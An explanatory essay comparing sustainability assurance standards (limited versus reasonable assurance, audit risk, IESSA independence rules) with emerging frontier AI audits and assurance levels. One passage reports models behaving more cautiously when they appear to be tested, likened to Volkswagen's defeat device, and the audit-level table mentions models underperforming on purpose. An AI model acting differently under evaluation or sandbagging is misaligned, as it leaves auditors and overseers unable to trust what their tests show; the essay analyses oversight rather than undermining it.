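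Financial analysts made more accurate forecasts about companies that had some sustainability assurance, but the mix of material and immaterial topics assured made no significant difference. The researchers take this to mean that analysts notice whether a company has assurance but don't yet distinguish between the topics it covers. If AI customers read reports in the same way, a developer could gain much of the benefit of assurance by having only its easiest topic assured.

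*The case for a broader approach to AI assurance* (Thomas, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI assurance concentrates on harm from using a system, such as an unfair decision about an individual, and largely ignores harm from building one, such as exploitative conditions for people who label training data, or pollution from mining the metals in computer chips. A system could therefore be labelled "ethical" after a check that ignored these harms. An AI assurer may have good reason to leave mines to supply-chain specialists, since laptop makers cause many of the same harms, but the seller then has no basis for calling the whole product ethical.

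### Checking a number and checking a process

An assurer can check a figure or the process behind it, and companies do not always make clear which they have bought. United Utilities, a British water company, said that an assurer had checked its climate report against a set of principles for effective disclosure. When the Oxford researchers asked what this covered, a spokesperson described it as assurance "of effective disclosure rather than assurance of data". A different firm had checked the company's greenhouse gas figures. United Utilities maintains that its reporting makes the distinction clear, but the researchers thought readers could easily assume that someone had checked all the data in the climate report.

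The two checks support different conclusions. If the assurer recalculates the manufacturer's emissions from fuel invoices, the reader learns that last year's total is about right, but gets little evidence about next year's. Examining how the company collects and reviews its invoices gives the reader some reason to expect sound figures in future, but, as with the manufacturer's energy-management certificate, the total may still be wrong.

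In AI, *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) argues for checking both process and outcomes. It reserves the word "assurance" for checks that cover both, and calls a check on outcomes alone an audit. Its method starts with a chart of who should be responsible for what at each stage of a system's life, from the first proposal to monitoring after launch. The assurer interviews the people involved, including users and those affected by the system's decisions. It also examines data, models and test results, then grades the work against written descriptions of good practice.

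The researchers tried the method on a large company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's housing-allocation tool, and found problems specific to each. But they applied the method themselves, so the trials provide little evidence of whether two unconnected assurers would award the same grades, as the reliability test requires.

### Four objects of AI assurance

AI assurers can choose a much narrower or broader subject than the housing tool, and what a reader can learn from a clean report depends on that choice.

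Some audits check a single metric, such as the impact ratio that New York City requires for hiring tools. From a clean report, a reader can conclude that the tool selected each group at the stated rates in the auditor's data. The report doesn't show whether the tool is fair to older or disabled applicants, whom the ratio does not cover, or whether it finds good employees, since a tool that chose applicants at random would also have an impact ratio close to 1.

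A check on a deployed system, such as the housing agency's tool, could cover the data, the model, the staff who act on the tool's recommendations and how applicants appeal. A clean report would support the view that this version worked acceptably in this agency during the review period. It would be much weaker evidence about the same software in another agency, which may have different applicants, or staff who follow the recommendations without reading the case file.

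Auditors can check an organisation's AI management system against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023. The organisation decides which of its AI activities to include, then assesses the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, chooses controls, and uses internal audits and management reviews to see whether it is following them. Kim and colleagues place the standard among tools that organisations mainly use to govern themselves. Certification adds an outside check, and certificates normally last three years, with yearly follow-up visits.

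A customer can infer from the certificate that the company has a working routine for finding and handling AI risks, but not that any particular model is accurate, unbiased or safe, because the standard sets no pass mark for those qualities. Two companies can hold the same certificate even if one tolerates far more risk than the other. The customer should also read the certificate's scope, since a bank might include its customer-service chatbot and leave out the model that decides who gets a loan.

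**A whole company's safety practice** is the broadest of the four, and the closest to the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit against the developer's own safety framework. A reader can conclude from a clean report that the developer followed its framework, but not that the framework is strict enough. Suppose the framework requires only that the developer test every new model for help with biological weapons before release. A developer that runs the test, gets a worrying result and releases the model anyway has still complied with the framework.

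The assurer also needs more than a set of invoices. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' risk teams. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, responded to the idea in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* He said auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are no more use to them than none. He also thinks the audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. Few audits will meet that standard, and a proposed scale of AI Assurance Levels would grade how much confidence each audit can give.

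Under Amodei's proposal, the evaluators could publish their findings, but Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, though not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Chiodo regards any right to redact as a serious mistake. The IAASB guide takes a middle position on sustainability information. It warns that criteria may not be relevant or complete if they let a company withhold confidential information, but accepts an exception in extremely rare cases where disclosure would do more harm than good. Instructions for making a weapon would surely qualify. A blanket exception for proprietary information would be much harder to defend, because a developer could call almost anything about its models proprietary.

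### Subject matter that changes or reacts to the test

An emissions figure covers a period that has already ended, so the manufacturer can no longer change how much diesel it burned. It may later find a mistake and publish a corrected figure, called a restatement.

An AI system can change the day after the assurer finishes. The developer may retrain the model, rewrite its standing instructions or connect it to new tools, and a customer may start using it for something nobody tested. A hiring tool's impact ratio could fall from 0.9 in January to 0.6 by June. An assurer can reduce this problem by naming the exact version in its conclusion and listing the changes that would require a new check. This would stop careful readers from relying on an outdated report. It would also make assurance more expensive for developers that update their systems often, and give them a reason to argue that each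 update is minor.

Unlike a boiler in an emissions assurance engagement, a model may also behave differently when it is examined. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, reported an experiment in which they gave advanced models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports that the differences were small on average. But when the user appeared to work for an AI lab, answers tended to be more cautious, and the models' reasoning was longer and more critical.

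A small average difference would matter little for a bias audit that uses records of thousands of real job applications. It matters more when an assurer is looking for rare and dangerous behaviour, because slightly more caution during the test could hide it. Older models sometimes gave assurers a clue by revealing in their written reasoning that they had identified the user, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says this is no longer visible in newer models.

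Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers helped to expose this by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software deliberately, but an AI model can learn in training to behave differently when tested without anyone intending it, so an AI assurer may find no code written for that purpose and no engineer who planned it.

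Chiodo recommends something like a road test, in which the assurer samples the model's behaviour when the model has no sign of being checked. Steinhardt is not convinced by reviewing random samples of real use, because such a review can't reveal a new problem before it happens. For example, a sample of last month's conversations would probably contain no attempt to build a biological weapon, so the assurer would still have to stage one and accept that the model might detect the test.

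## Limited and reasonable assurance

Two assurers can check the same emissions figure against the same criteria and do very different amounts of work. Assurance standards use the term "engagement risk" for the risk that an assurer gives a clean conclusion on a figure that is materially misstated. Under ISSA 5000, an assurer who gives reasonable assurance must reduce this risk to an acceptably low level. An assurer who gives limited assurance may accept a higher risk, provided the work still meaningfully increases readers' confidence.

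Limited assurance covers a wide range. At the lower end, the work must raise readers' confidence by an amount that is "clearly more than inconsequential", according to the IAASB guide. At the upper end, it falls just short of reasonable assurance. The standard sets no minimum amount of testing, so readers can't tell from the label "limited" how much the assurer did. Reasonable assurance isn't a guarantee either, because the assurer tests samples and much of the evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

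### How the work differs

Suppose the manufacturer in the earlier example wants assurance on its emissions figure of 100,000 tonnes. At either level, the assurer starts by asking how the figure could be wrong, how likely that is and how large the error might be. In a limited engagement, it can ask this about the figure as a whole, but in a reasonable engagement it has to consider separate claims within the figure, known as assertions. For example, one assertion is that the total includes every site, and another is that the company used the right factors to convert fuel into tonnes. Considering these separately helps the assurer target its tests, since finding a missing site takes different evidence from finding a wrong conversion factor.

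The assurer must also understand the company's controls, which are routines that prevent or catch errors, such as a supervisor comparing invoices with the spreadsheet. For limited assurance, it can often do this by asking alone. It needs to know which risks the company has identified, but not how the company looked for them. For reasonable assurance, it must also observe the work or inspect documents, and judge whether the company's process for finding risks is good enough.

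The lighter approach can overlook a depot missing from the list of sites. A manager who has never thought about leased depots will honestly tell the assurer that the list has no known problems. An assurer who examines how the company compiles the list may notice that nobody compares it with the company's leases. The IAASB guide warns that a company may report no risks because its process for finding them is poor.

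Testing at the two levels differs mainly in precision. Suppose the manufacturer's emissions usually follow its output closely. The next year output falls by 5%, and the company reports that emissions fell from 100,000 tonnes to 90,000. An assurer giving limited assurance may check only whether emissions moved in the expected direction, which they did. An assurer giving reasonable assurance would predict a figure of about 95,000 tonnes and would have to find out why the reported figure was 5,000 tonnes lower.

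For the highest risks in a reasonable assurance engagement, the assurer has to test the figures themselves, not just the controls around them. It might recalculate emissions from fuel invoices or ask the supplier to confirm the quantities. Even for these risks, ISSA 5000 doesn't specifically require the assurer to go back to source documents. A precise comparison, like the one with output, can sometimes provide enough evidence.

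The two levels also differ in what the assurer does after finding something odd. In the guide's example, a company's water use has dropped sharply although production has stayed the same. Managers explain that they fixed leaks and installed low-flow fittings. For limited assurance, the assurer must consider this explanation and decide whether to do more, such as look at the repair invoices. For reasonable assurance, it must get further evidence, and may check the water utility's bills as well.

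However, a limited assurer that comes to believe the figure may contain a material misstatement has to do what the guide calls a "deep dive", investigating until it can either confirm the misstatement or conclude that one is unlikely. If nothing raises its suspicion, it can stop after the planned work. A reasonable assurer has to revise its risk assessment and continue until it has enough evidence to support the figure. The main weakness of limited assurance is therefore that the planned work may be too light to raise the suspicion that would lead to a deep dive.

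At both levels, the assurer asks the company to correct any material misstatement and changes its conclusion if the company refuses. If all is well, the clean conclusions might read as follows:

| | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Negative | Positive |
| Wording | "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the company's emissions figure is not fairly presented, in all material respects, under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol." | "In our opinion, the company's emissions figure is fairly presented, in all material respects, under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol." |
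| Meaning | The assurer did a limited amount of work and found no unresolved sign of material error | The assurer has enough evidence to support the figure |

The negative form is accurate but easy to misread, because an assurer could write the same sentence after doing very little work or a great deal. The model wording in the IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) therefore adds that the level of assurance is "substantially lower" than in a reasonable assurance engagement. Limited assurance reports also include a summary of the work, which is the best place to find out how much the assurer did within the wide range that limited assurance allows.

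### The audit risk model

Financial auditors have a simple formula for relating risk to work:

**audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk**

Audit risk is the chance that the published figure contains a material misstatement the auditor didn't notice. Inherent risk is the chance that such a misstatement would arise if the company had no controls. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls miss it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests miss it too. The auditor can't change the first two during the engagement, so it reaches its target audit risk by adjusting how much it tests.

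Suppose an assurer wants an audit risk of no more than 5%. It assumes that without controls the manufacturer's figure would certainly contain a material error, so inherent risk is 100%, and that the controls catch half of such errors, so control risk is 50%. Detection risk can then be at most:

0.05 ÷ (1.00 × 0.50) = 0.10, or 10%

If a limited engagement tolerated an audit risk of 30%, detection risk could be as high as:

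0.30 ÷ (1.00 × 0.50) = 0.60, or 60%

The 30% is only an illustration, because the standards set no figure for either level, but it shows how far apart the two could be. Out of 100 companies like this one, 50 would have a material error that their own controls had missed. Reasonable assurance would find 45 of these errors and miss 5, while limited assurance would find 20 and miss 30. If the companies corrected every error found, all 100 would receive clean conclusions, and readers could not tell which conclusions were wrong.

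Good controls reduce the testing an assurer has to do. If the manufacturer's controls caught 90% of errors, the risk before any testing would be 10%. That is already below the limited assurer's 30% target, but the reasonable assurer would still have to catch half of the remaining errors. Similarly, under ISSA 5000, an assurer generally doesn't have to test further if it judges that a risk is already acceptable for the level of assurance. In a reasonable assurance engagement, however, it must still consider testing any material disclosure.

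The percentages are judgments, and multiplying them assumes that the risks are independent. Dishonest managers can raise all three risks at once by inventing a figure, overriding the control that should catch it and giving the assurer a false invoice.

### What readers take from each level

The difference between limited and reasonable assurance is "often poorly understood", according to *Limited vs reasonable assurance* (2024) by ICAEW, an English accountants' institute. Experiments suggest that readers notice the difference but don't adjust their confidence enough.

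*Managing Expectations* (Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues, 2025) compared 110 experienced auditors with 117 MBA students, who stood in for ordinary investors. Participants read about a fictional electronics manufacturer that was under pressure to use less fresh water and had beaten its target for the year. Each participant saw one of two versions, in which an auditor had given either limited or reasonable assurance on the company's report. Participants then rated, from 1 to 11, how confident they were that the water disclosure was fairly stated, accurate and complete, and the researchers averaged the ratings.

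| | Reasonable assurance | Limited assurance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors | 7.52 | 5.80 | 1.72 |
| MBA students | 7.38 | 6.49 | 0.89 |

The students and auditors had almost the same confidence in reasonable assurance. When assurance was limited instead, the students' confidence fell only about half as much as the auditors'. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that investors may rely too heavily on limited assurance. It made no significant difference whether the company's report covered six topics chosen for investors or 28 chosen for a wider audience.

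The evidence that the students reacted less strongly is fairly weak, since it passes the usual statistical threshold only on a one-sided test. The auditors' answers are informed opinions about what each level is worth, and nobody measured how often such reports are wrong. However, the experiment may understate the problem, because the researchers checked that participants had noticed the level of assurance and corrected those who had not, which nobody does for an investor who skims a company's website and sees the word "assured".

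Earlier experiments reviewed by Bhaskar and colleagues also found that investors had more confidence in reasonable assurance. The levels therefore mean something to readers, but a two-paragraph explanation of limited assurance may not convey how much less work it involves than reasonable assurance. An AI developer's customers would probably find the difference even harder to understand, as most have never read an assurance statement.

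### Why limited assurance became the norm

Few companies voluntarily buy reasonable assurance, the higher level. Bhaskar and colleagues cite data showing that fewer than 10% of reporting companies in each half of the Russell 1000, an index of large US companies, chose it for 2023.

Cost is one reason, and the assurer's fee is only part of it. A company may have tracked its revenue for decades but collected accident data from its subsidiaries for only two years, in spreadsheets that each subsidiary designed for itself. It might have to rebuild those records before an assurer could give a positive opinion. IFAC explains that many governments phase in assurance requirements to allow for this, starting with limited assurance and sometimes with only a few topics.

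The experiment suggests another reason, which is that a finance director might not think reasonable assurance is worth the extra cost. Moving from no assurance to limited assurance would give a company some credibility, but moving from limited to reasonable assurance raised the students' confidence by less than one point out of 11. Assurers also have some reason to be cautious, because the auditors in the experiment thought that reasonable assurance exposed their firm to more risk of lawsuits and reputational damage.

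Some governments have planned to raise the required level of assurance later. California's SB 253 calls for reasonable assurance on Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions from 2030. Brazil planned to require reasonable assurance from 2026.

The EU had a similar plan. The CSRD started with limited assurance, and the European Commission was to adopt standards for reasonable assurance by 1 October 2028 if an assessment showed that the change was feasible for auditors and companies. This would have given companies several years to improve their records and assurers time to learn the work. Sustainability information could then have had a level of assurance closer to that of financial accounts.

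The EU abandoned the plan before making that assessment. *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026) removed the requirement to adopt the standards, and the only reason it gave was to avoid higher assurance costs for companies. It also postponed the deadline for EU standards on limited assurance from October 2026 to July 2027, after companies complained about how assurers were doing the work. The first companies had already obtained limited assurance for their 2024 reports without a common EU standard.

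The cost argument has some merit. The directive's reporting standards cover far more than emissions, and reasonable assurance on all of them would extend to descriptions of policies and estimates from suppliers. More testing adds little assurance about a disclosure if the criteria are vague or another company holds the evidence. Those who already found limited assurance burdensome had good reason to expect reasonable assurance to be more so.

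But the EU had also cut the number of companies covered. It defended the new thresholds partly on the grounds that the largest companies are the most able to absorb the costs of reporting, yet it then excused those same companies from reasonable assurance because of cost. Ceres, an American non-profit that works with investors on climate issues, argues that limited assurance has little value for investors and may give false comfort. In a 2022 PwC survey, 75% of investors said that assurance at the level of a financial audit would do the most to increase their confidence in ESG reporting. However, PwC sells such assurance, and the investors would not pay for it directly.

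Bhaskar and colleagues support the concern about false comfort but say they can't tell from their results whether reasonable assurance is worth its cost. That also depends on whether deeper checks produce better figures. The EU could have required reasonable assurance for Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions and kept limited assurance for the rest, since ISSA 5000 allows both levels in one engagement. This seems a better way to limit costs than dropping reasonable assurance for everything, because the extra spending would have gone where the criteria were clearest.

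### AI Assurance Levels

AI assurance has no established equivalent of the two levels. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a scale of four for audits of companies that develop the most advanced models. At higher levels, the assurer sees more, stays longer and takes less on trust:

| Level | Duration | Access | Main procedures | Resistance to deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
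| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Can query several versions of one system and switch some safety filters off; sees a little internal information | Tests for dangerous capabilities, some red teaming, document review and interviews with key staff | Low. The assurer takes the company's statements largely at face value |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Has partial access to the workings of key systems, as well as safety documents, decision records and staff in several departments | Repeats a sample of the company's own tests, looks for models that underperform on purpose, and checks that the audited model is the one in use | Moderate. The assurer can catch carelessness and selective reporting, but not sophisticated fraud |
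| AAL-3, high | Several years | Has full access to all models, training data and relevant communications, and may examine anything | Monitors systems continuously, reviews major decisions as they happen and accounts for the company's computing power | High. The assurer can catch most concealment, unless someone has compromised the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Has everything in AAL-3, plus tamper-evident records and access to sites at short notice | Uses several independent teams, hardware checks, surprise inspections and rewards for whistleblowers | Very high. The assurer should catch even well-funded deception, unless the method is completely new |

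Suppose a developer has secretly trained a second, more dangerous model. An AAL-1 assurer would probably never learn of it, because the assurer examines only the system the company presents. An AAL-2 assurer would see some records of how the company used its computer chips, but might miss a gap outside its sample. At AAL-3, the assurer would compare all known training with the total computing power available, and a large unexplained amount would reveal the second model. AAL-4 is for cases where the company might falsify the records. Brundage and colleagues base it partly on arms control, where each side assumes the other may cheat.

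They recommended that every frontier AI developer have at least an AAL-1 audit and that the leading companies soon move up to AAL-2. They considered AAL-1 achievable in January 2026 and thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year if companies and assurers invested in it. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible, but with enough investment AAL-3 might become so in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

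The paper roughly estimates that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. These are small sums for a company that spends billions on development, so the EU's cost argument is much weaker here. Secrecy is a more serious obstacle, because an assurer with full access could leak a model or the methods used to train it. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain business from its recommendations, but the paper states openly how little an AAL-1 audit can establish.

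### How the two scales compare

Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 "limited assurance", and it closely resembles the accounting level in one respect, the negative form of its conclusion. In their example, the assurer reports finding no evidence, during three weeks of testing, that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A reader could mistake this for a statement that the system can't do so.

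In sustainability assurance, only the depth of the check changes between levels, so an accountant can give either limited or reasonable assurance on the same 100,000 tonnes. On the AI scale, the subject matter also grows, from one system at AAL-1 to the whole company at AAL-3. A customer who wants a very thorough check of one hospital chatbot therefore has no obvious level to choose. And a reader can't treat AAL-1 as a quick version of AAL-3, because AAL-1 leaves out most of the company.

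AAL-1 also relies more on the company's own statements than readers might expect from its name. Under ISSA 5000, an assurer must consider both fraud and error even in a limited engagement, although it may do little to look for fraud. At AAL-1 and AAL-2, the assurer largely assumes the company is not trying to deceive it. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that an AAL-1 engagement would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields.

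No AAL corresponds exactly to reasonable assurance. An AAL-2 assurer relies mainly on evidence it has gathered itself, as a financial auditor does, but knows little about the parts of the company it has not sampled. At AAL-3, the assurer's conclusion is very likely to be right, which is closer to what readers expect of a financial audit. Leading AI companies that follow the advice to aim for AAL-2 would therefore probably get less assurance than they already get for their accounts.

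The AI scale does have one advantage over the accounting levels: readers can tell from a label such as "AAL-1" roughly how long the assurer spent and what it could see. "Limited assurance" could describe anything from a brief review to something near a full audit. AI assurers could borrow the deep-dive rule from accounting. If a model gave one worrying answer on the last day of a three-week engagement, the rule would oblige the assurer to keep going until it could explain the answer, even past the contract's end date.

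### How much a clean set of tests can prove

At AAL-1, much of the evidence comes from asking the model questions and counting the bad answers. Suppose an assurer sends a chatbot 300 dangerous requests and it refuses them all. This doesn't show that the chatbot never complies, because the test could easily have missed a rare failure.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result, statisticians usually look for the value of *p* that would produce such a result only 5% of the time:

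(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small values of *p*, the solution, called the 95% upper bound, is approximately 3/*n*. After 300 tests without a failure, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. To support a claim that the chatbot fails no more than once in 10,000 requests, the assurer would need about 30,000 tests without a failure.

Even that rate might not be low enough. A service that received 10 million such requests a day could fail 1,000 times at a rate of 1 in 10,000, and 100,000 times at 1%.

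The calculation depends on several assumptions that an AI assurer often can't meet. One is that the tests are independent. If an assurer writes ten dangerous requests and rewords each of them 30 times, it has 300 tests, but the chatbot may treat all 30 versions of a request alike. The 300 tests might then provide little more evidence than ten, which would support an upper bound of about 26%.

The tests also have to resemble the requests the system will receive in use. This may be possible for a customer-service chatbot with a year of records. It is much harder when testing for misuse, because an attacker doesn't choose requests at random. Someone who finds a wording that works can use it every time and share it with others, so an assurer who measures the failure rate on ordinary requests learns little about what a determined attacker could achieve.

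The person or software marking the answers also has to recognise each failure. If the marker misses half of them, the bound on the failure rate doubles, and 300 apparently clean tests support a bound of only 2%. Finally, the model has to stay the same and behave in use as it did in the test. An update can make the old result irrelevant, and some models behave differently when the input shows signs of a test.

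The manufacturer's assurer has an easier task because it could check every one of last year's fuel invoices if necessary. An AI assurer can't list every request that a chatbot might receive. It can automatically test the chatbot on 30,000 short questions with little effort, but if an expert needed ten minutes to mark each answer, the marking would take 5,000 hours.

Testing the controls can reduce the work, as it can in a financial audit. Suppose the developer runs a separate monitor that blocks the chatbot's dangerous answers. The assurer could run 300 tests on the chatbot and another 300 on the monitor, using dangerous answers that it should block. If neither failed a test, the upper bound on each failure rate would be 1%. Multiplying the two bounds, as in the audit risk model, gives 1 in 10,000 after 600 tests, instead of the 30,000 needed when testing the chatbot alone. The saving disappears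 if the two tend to fail together. A request written in code might get past both the chatbot and a monitor built from the same model, so the assurer would need to know how the developer built the monitor before multiplying the bounds.

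## Advice and assurance from the same firm

A firm that helped build a chatbot's monitor already knows how the monitor works, so it could check it faster and more cheaply than another firm, but it would be judging its own work. Companies that publish emissions figures face the same trade-off, because the consultants who understand their records best are often the ones who designed them.

### Self-review, fees and familiarity

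Suppose the manufacturer hires a consultancy to design its emissions spreadsheet, and the consultancy assumes that a litre of diesel emits 2.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide instead of 2.7. For ten million litres, the spreadsheet then gives 24,000 tonnes instead of 27,000. If the same firm later assures the figure, it may recalculate with the same factor, get 24,000 tonnes again and find nothing wrong. This is a self-review threat, the risk that a firm judges work it helped to produce. It can cause harm even if nobody is dishonest. Even a separate team may miss the error if it uses the firm's usual method, and a team that notices has to tell the client that a colleague made a mistake.

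Advisory fees can discourage a firm from refusing a clean conclusion even if its advice has nothing to do with emissions. Suppose the firm makes a profit of $20,000 a year from assuring the manufacturer's figure and $400,000 from advising it on tax. If there is a 25% chance that refusing a clean conclusion would lose the firm the client altogether, the expected cost of refusing is $105,000 in annual profit. Without the tax work, it would be $5,000.

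An assurer can become too familiar with a client even without a consulting contract or a large fee. An assurer who has dealt with the same sustainability manager for ten years may accept an explanation that a newcomer would check.

Having different people do the advisory and assurance work reduces the risk from familiarity and, to some extent, the risk from self-review. It does little about the risk from fees, because the profit still goes to the same firm.

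### What the IESSA forbids

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), which works alongside the IAASB, launched its International Ethics Standards for Sustainability Assurance (IESSA) in January 2025. The new independence rules cover reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, so for a company that reports by calendar year, they will first apply to its 2027 figures.

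The rules are strictest for public interest entities, which are mainly listed companies, banks and insurers. HKICPA's *Ethics Standards for Sustainability Assurance and Other Revisions to the Code* (2025), the text as adopted by Hong Kong's accounting institute, requires a firm to consider, before selling another service to a client, whether the results could affect the sustainability information, the records behind it or the controls over it. The firm must also consider whether its assurance team would evaluate or rely on that work. If both are possible, the firm can't sell the service to a public interest entity whose information it assures. The ban applies even if separate teams do the work or the sums involved are small.

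The consultancy's spreadsheet would clearly fail this test. IESBA's *Summary of Prohibitions in the IESSA* (2025) lists other services that might fail it, including valuations, internal audit, IT systems and legal advice. The ban extends to software that the firm sells or licenses, and to services from other firms in its network. A large accounting firm therefore can't avoid the ban by having its German member firm design the records and its British one assure them.

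For a private company, the assurer may help to prepare the data only if the work is routine and the firm deals with any remaining threat to its independence. Entering invoices that the client has already classified would probably count as routine, but choosing the conversion factor would not, because it takes professional judgment. Possible safeguards include using staff from outside the assurance team and having someone who wasn't involved review the work.

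Under the IESSA, an assurer may propose a correction, comment on weak controls and recommend improvements, even at a listed company, provided the matter came up during the engagement and managers make the decisions. An assurer could tell the manufacturer that nobody compares its list of sites with its leases, but couldn't then build a system to compare them.

The rules prohibit assurance fees that depend on the result, and a firm can't pay the leader of an engagement for selling other services to that client. If a public interest entity keeps providing more than 15% of the firm's total fees, the firm must normally resign after the fifth year's opinion. This limit hardly affects the largest firms, since one with annual fees of $10 billion would exceed it only if a single client paid more than $1.5 billion. But a specialist firm with six clients that paid equally would exceed it with every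 client, because each would provide almost 17% of its fees.

To limit familiarity with the client, the person leading the engagement at a public interest entity must step down after seven years and stay away for five, though the firm can continue. If a firm has too few experts to rotate them, an independent regulator may exempt it and impose another check, such as a regular outside review. The ban on self-review has no similar exemption for firms with too few experts.

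The IESSA leaves many cases to judgment because no list could cover every service. The firm must identify the threat, consider how a reasonable and informed outsider would see it, and turn down the work if no safeguard is good enough. Stricter national laws take priority. Firms evidently still had questions about the details, since IESBA published further guidance on non-assurance services in September 2026, according to *International News*, a bulletin from Singapore's accounting institute, ISCA.

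### Which engagements get the full rules

IESBA reserved these independence rules for engagements that matter to the public as much as a financial audit does. According to IAASB and IESBA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), the rules apply only if the company reported under a general-purpose framework, meaning one designed for a wide range of readers. The company must also have published the information to help investors or others make decisions, or reported it because the law required it. The rules would not cover a report that the manufacturer prepares privately for its bank. The standards apply to both limited and reasonable assurance (IESBA, 2025).

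Other engagements come under Part 4B, an older section of IESBA's code. Accountants must follow it, but IESBA only encourages other assurers to do so.

IESBA can't compel an engineering consultancy to follow its rules. They become binding if a government or regulator adopts them, or if the consultancy works under ISSA 5000, which requires assurers to follow IESBA's code or rules that an appropriate authority considers at least as demanding. An engineer may then have two codes to follow. Under IESBA staff guidance (2025), the stricter provision applies where they overlap, unless the law prevents it. Using an ISO standard instead, as many American assurers do, creates no duty under the IESSA, although ISO has its own impartiality rules.

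Readers may not be able to tell which independence rules an assurer followed. Under ISSA 5000, the assurer states in its report that it complied with IESBA's code, but doesn't have to add the one line that would tell readers whether it followed the IESSA's independence rules or Part 4B.

These conditions would work badly if AI regulators copied them. A developer's own safety framework is not a general-purpose reporting framework, so an audit of whether the developer had followed it could fall outside the strict rules, even if many people relied on the result.

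### What studies of sustainability assurers found

Interviews suggest that assurers recognise the conflict as a familiar part of their job. For *Ethical Issues in the Assurance of Sustainability Reports* (2019), Boiral and colleagues interviewed 38 people who provide sustainability assurance. Most of the ethical problems they found involved commercial pressure, largely symbolic checks, the interdependence of auditing and consulting, and familiarity with clients. The interviewees also offered explanations of how they stayed impartial while keeping clients happy. A companion article, *Professionalizing the assurance of sustainability reports* (Boiral, Heras-Saizarbitoria and Brotherton, 2019), reports that accounting firms and consultancies questioned each other's professionalism, as one would expect of competitors. The interviews can't establish how often the conflict changed an assurer's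 conclusion.

The main argument for using one firm is that it already knows the client. The manufacturer's financial auditor has seen its lease payments, so it may notice a depot missing from the list of emissions sites. It also doesn't need to spend its first weeks learning how the company works, which should make the engagement cheaper.

In *Empirical analysis of the effect of the joint provision of audit*, Ruiz Barbadillo and Martínez Ferrero (2020) used international data from 2007 to 2016 to test this argument against the risk of dependence on fees. They found higher assurance quality when a company's financial auditor also assured its sustainability report. The difference was greater if the auditor specialised in the client's industry, which supports their view that knowledge from the financial audit carries over. Companies that chose the same firm for both may have differed in other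 ways, so this knowledge may not explain the whole result.

However, this finding is about one firm doing two checks. A financial auditor that assures an emissions figure didn't prepare that figure, so it isn't reviewing its own work. The study therefore gives little support for letting a firm assure records it designed.

IESBA makes a similar distinction. *IESBA publishes its sustainability standards*, a summary by the Scottish accountants' institute ICAS, explains that a large sustainability assurance fee doesn't threaten the financial auditor's independence if the IESSA's rules apply, because both engagements then have the same independence requirements. If Part 4B applies instead, the fee might be a threat, and the firm has to assess it.

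Companies don't seem to give much weight to independence when they choose an assurer. *The choice of incumbent financial auditors to provide sustainability assurance* (Ruiz Barbadillo and Martínez Ferrero, 2022) found that companies were more likely to pick their financial auditor if it specialised in their industry, but that the auditor's independence played no significant role. If AI companies choose in the same way, competition alone is unlikely to separate advice from assurance.

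*Outsider Oversight*, a 2022 paper on AI audits by Raji and colleagues, cites a finding that financial auditors tended to do lower-quality work if their clients were willing to buy other services from them in future. A ban on advising clients during an assurance engagement would leave that incentive in place, because a client could still hint at a later consulting contract.

### Firms that sell both services for AI

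The large accounting firms see AI assurance as a chance to repeat their success with sustainability. *Big Four firms race to develop audits for AI products* (Kissin, 2025) reported that Deloitte, EY and PwC were preparing to launch AI assurance services. These firms also have large consulting businesses.

PwC UK (2025) launched its AI assurance service in July 2025 and said it "complements, but is distinct from" its existing advice on AI risks, controls and governance. PwC was also already helping clients test and validate AI tools. PwC's *Building trust in your AI systems* describes a service that runs from an initial readiness assessment to formal independent assurance. A readiness assessment needn't create a self-review threat if PwC only points out gaps, but PwC would create one if it designed the missing controls and then gave a conclusion on them.

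KPMG sells a similar range. KPMG's *AI Trust* (2026) offers to design and implement programmes for complying with rules such as the EU AI Act, and the firm's American website lists AI Trust and AI Assurance in the same portfolio. CPA Practice Advisor's *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings* quotes the firm's head of advisory praising an "integrated AI readiness and assurance approach". But a notice in KPMG's guide to trusted AI (2026) warns that some of the services the guide describes "may not be permissible", probably because financial auditors can't sell certain services to companies they audit.

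Specialist firms also combine advice and assurance. *AI auditing* (2024) describes ORCAA and BABL AI as consultancies that carry out audits and help companies comply with laws such as New York City's Local Law 144. Eticas, another consultancy that audits algorithms, has developed software to help employers comply with the same law, according to *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025), written by its founder and its lead data scientist. An auditor can safely use its own software to test a hiring tool, but if the employer uses that software to produce its impact ratios and the auditor then checks them, the auditor is relying on its own work.

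A firm that sells both advice and assurance has a self-review problem only if the same client buys both and the advice affects what the firm later checks. An accounting firm that gives formal assurance on an AI system has to follow its profession's general independence rules, but a specialist from outside the profession may have no equivalent rules.

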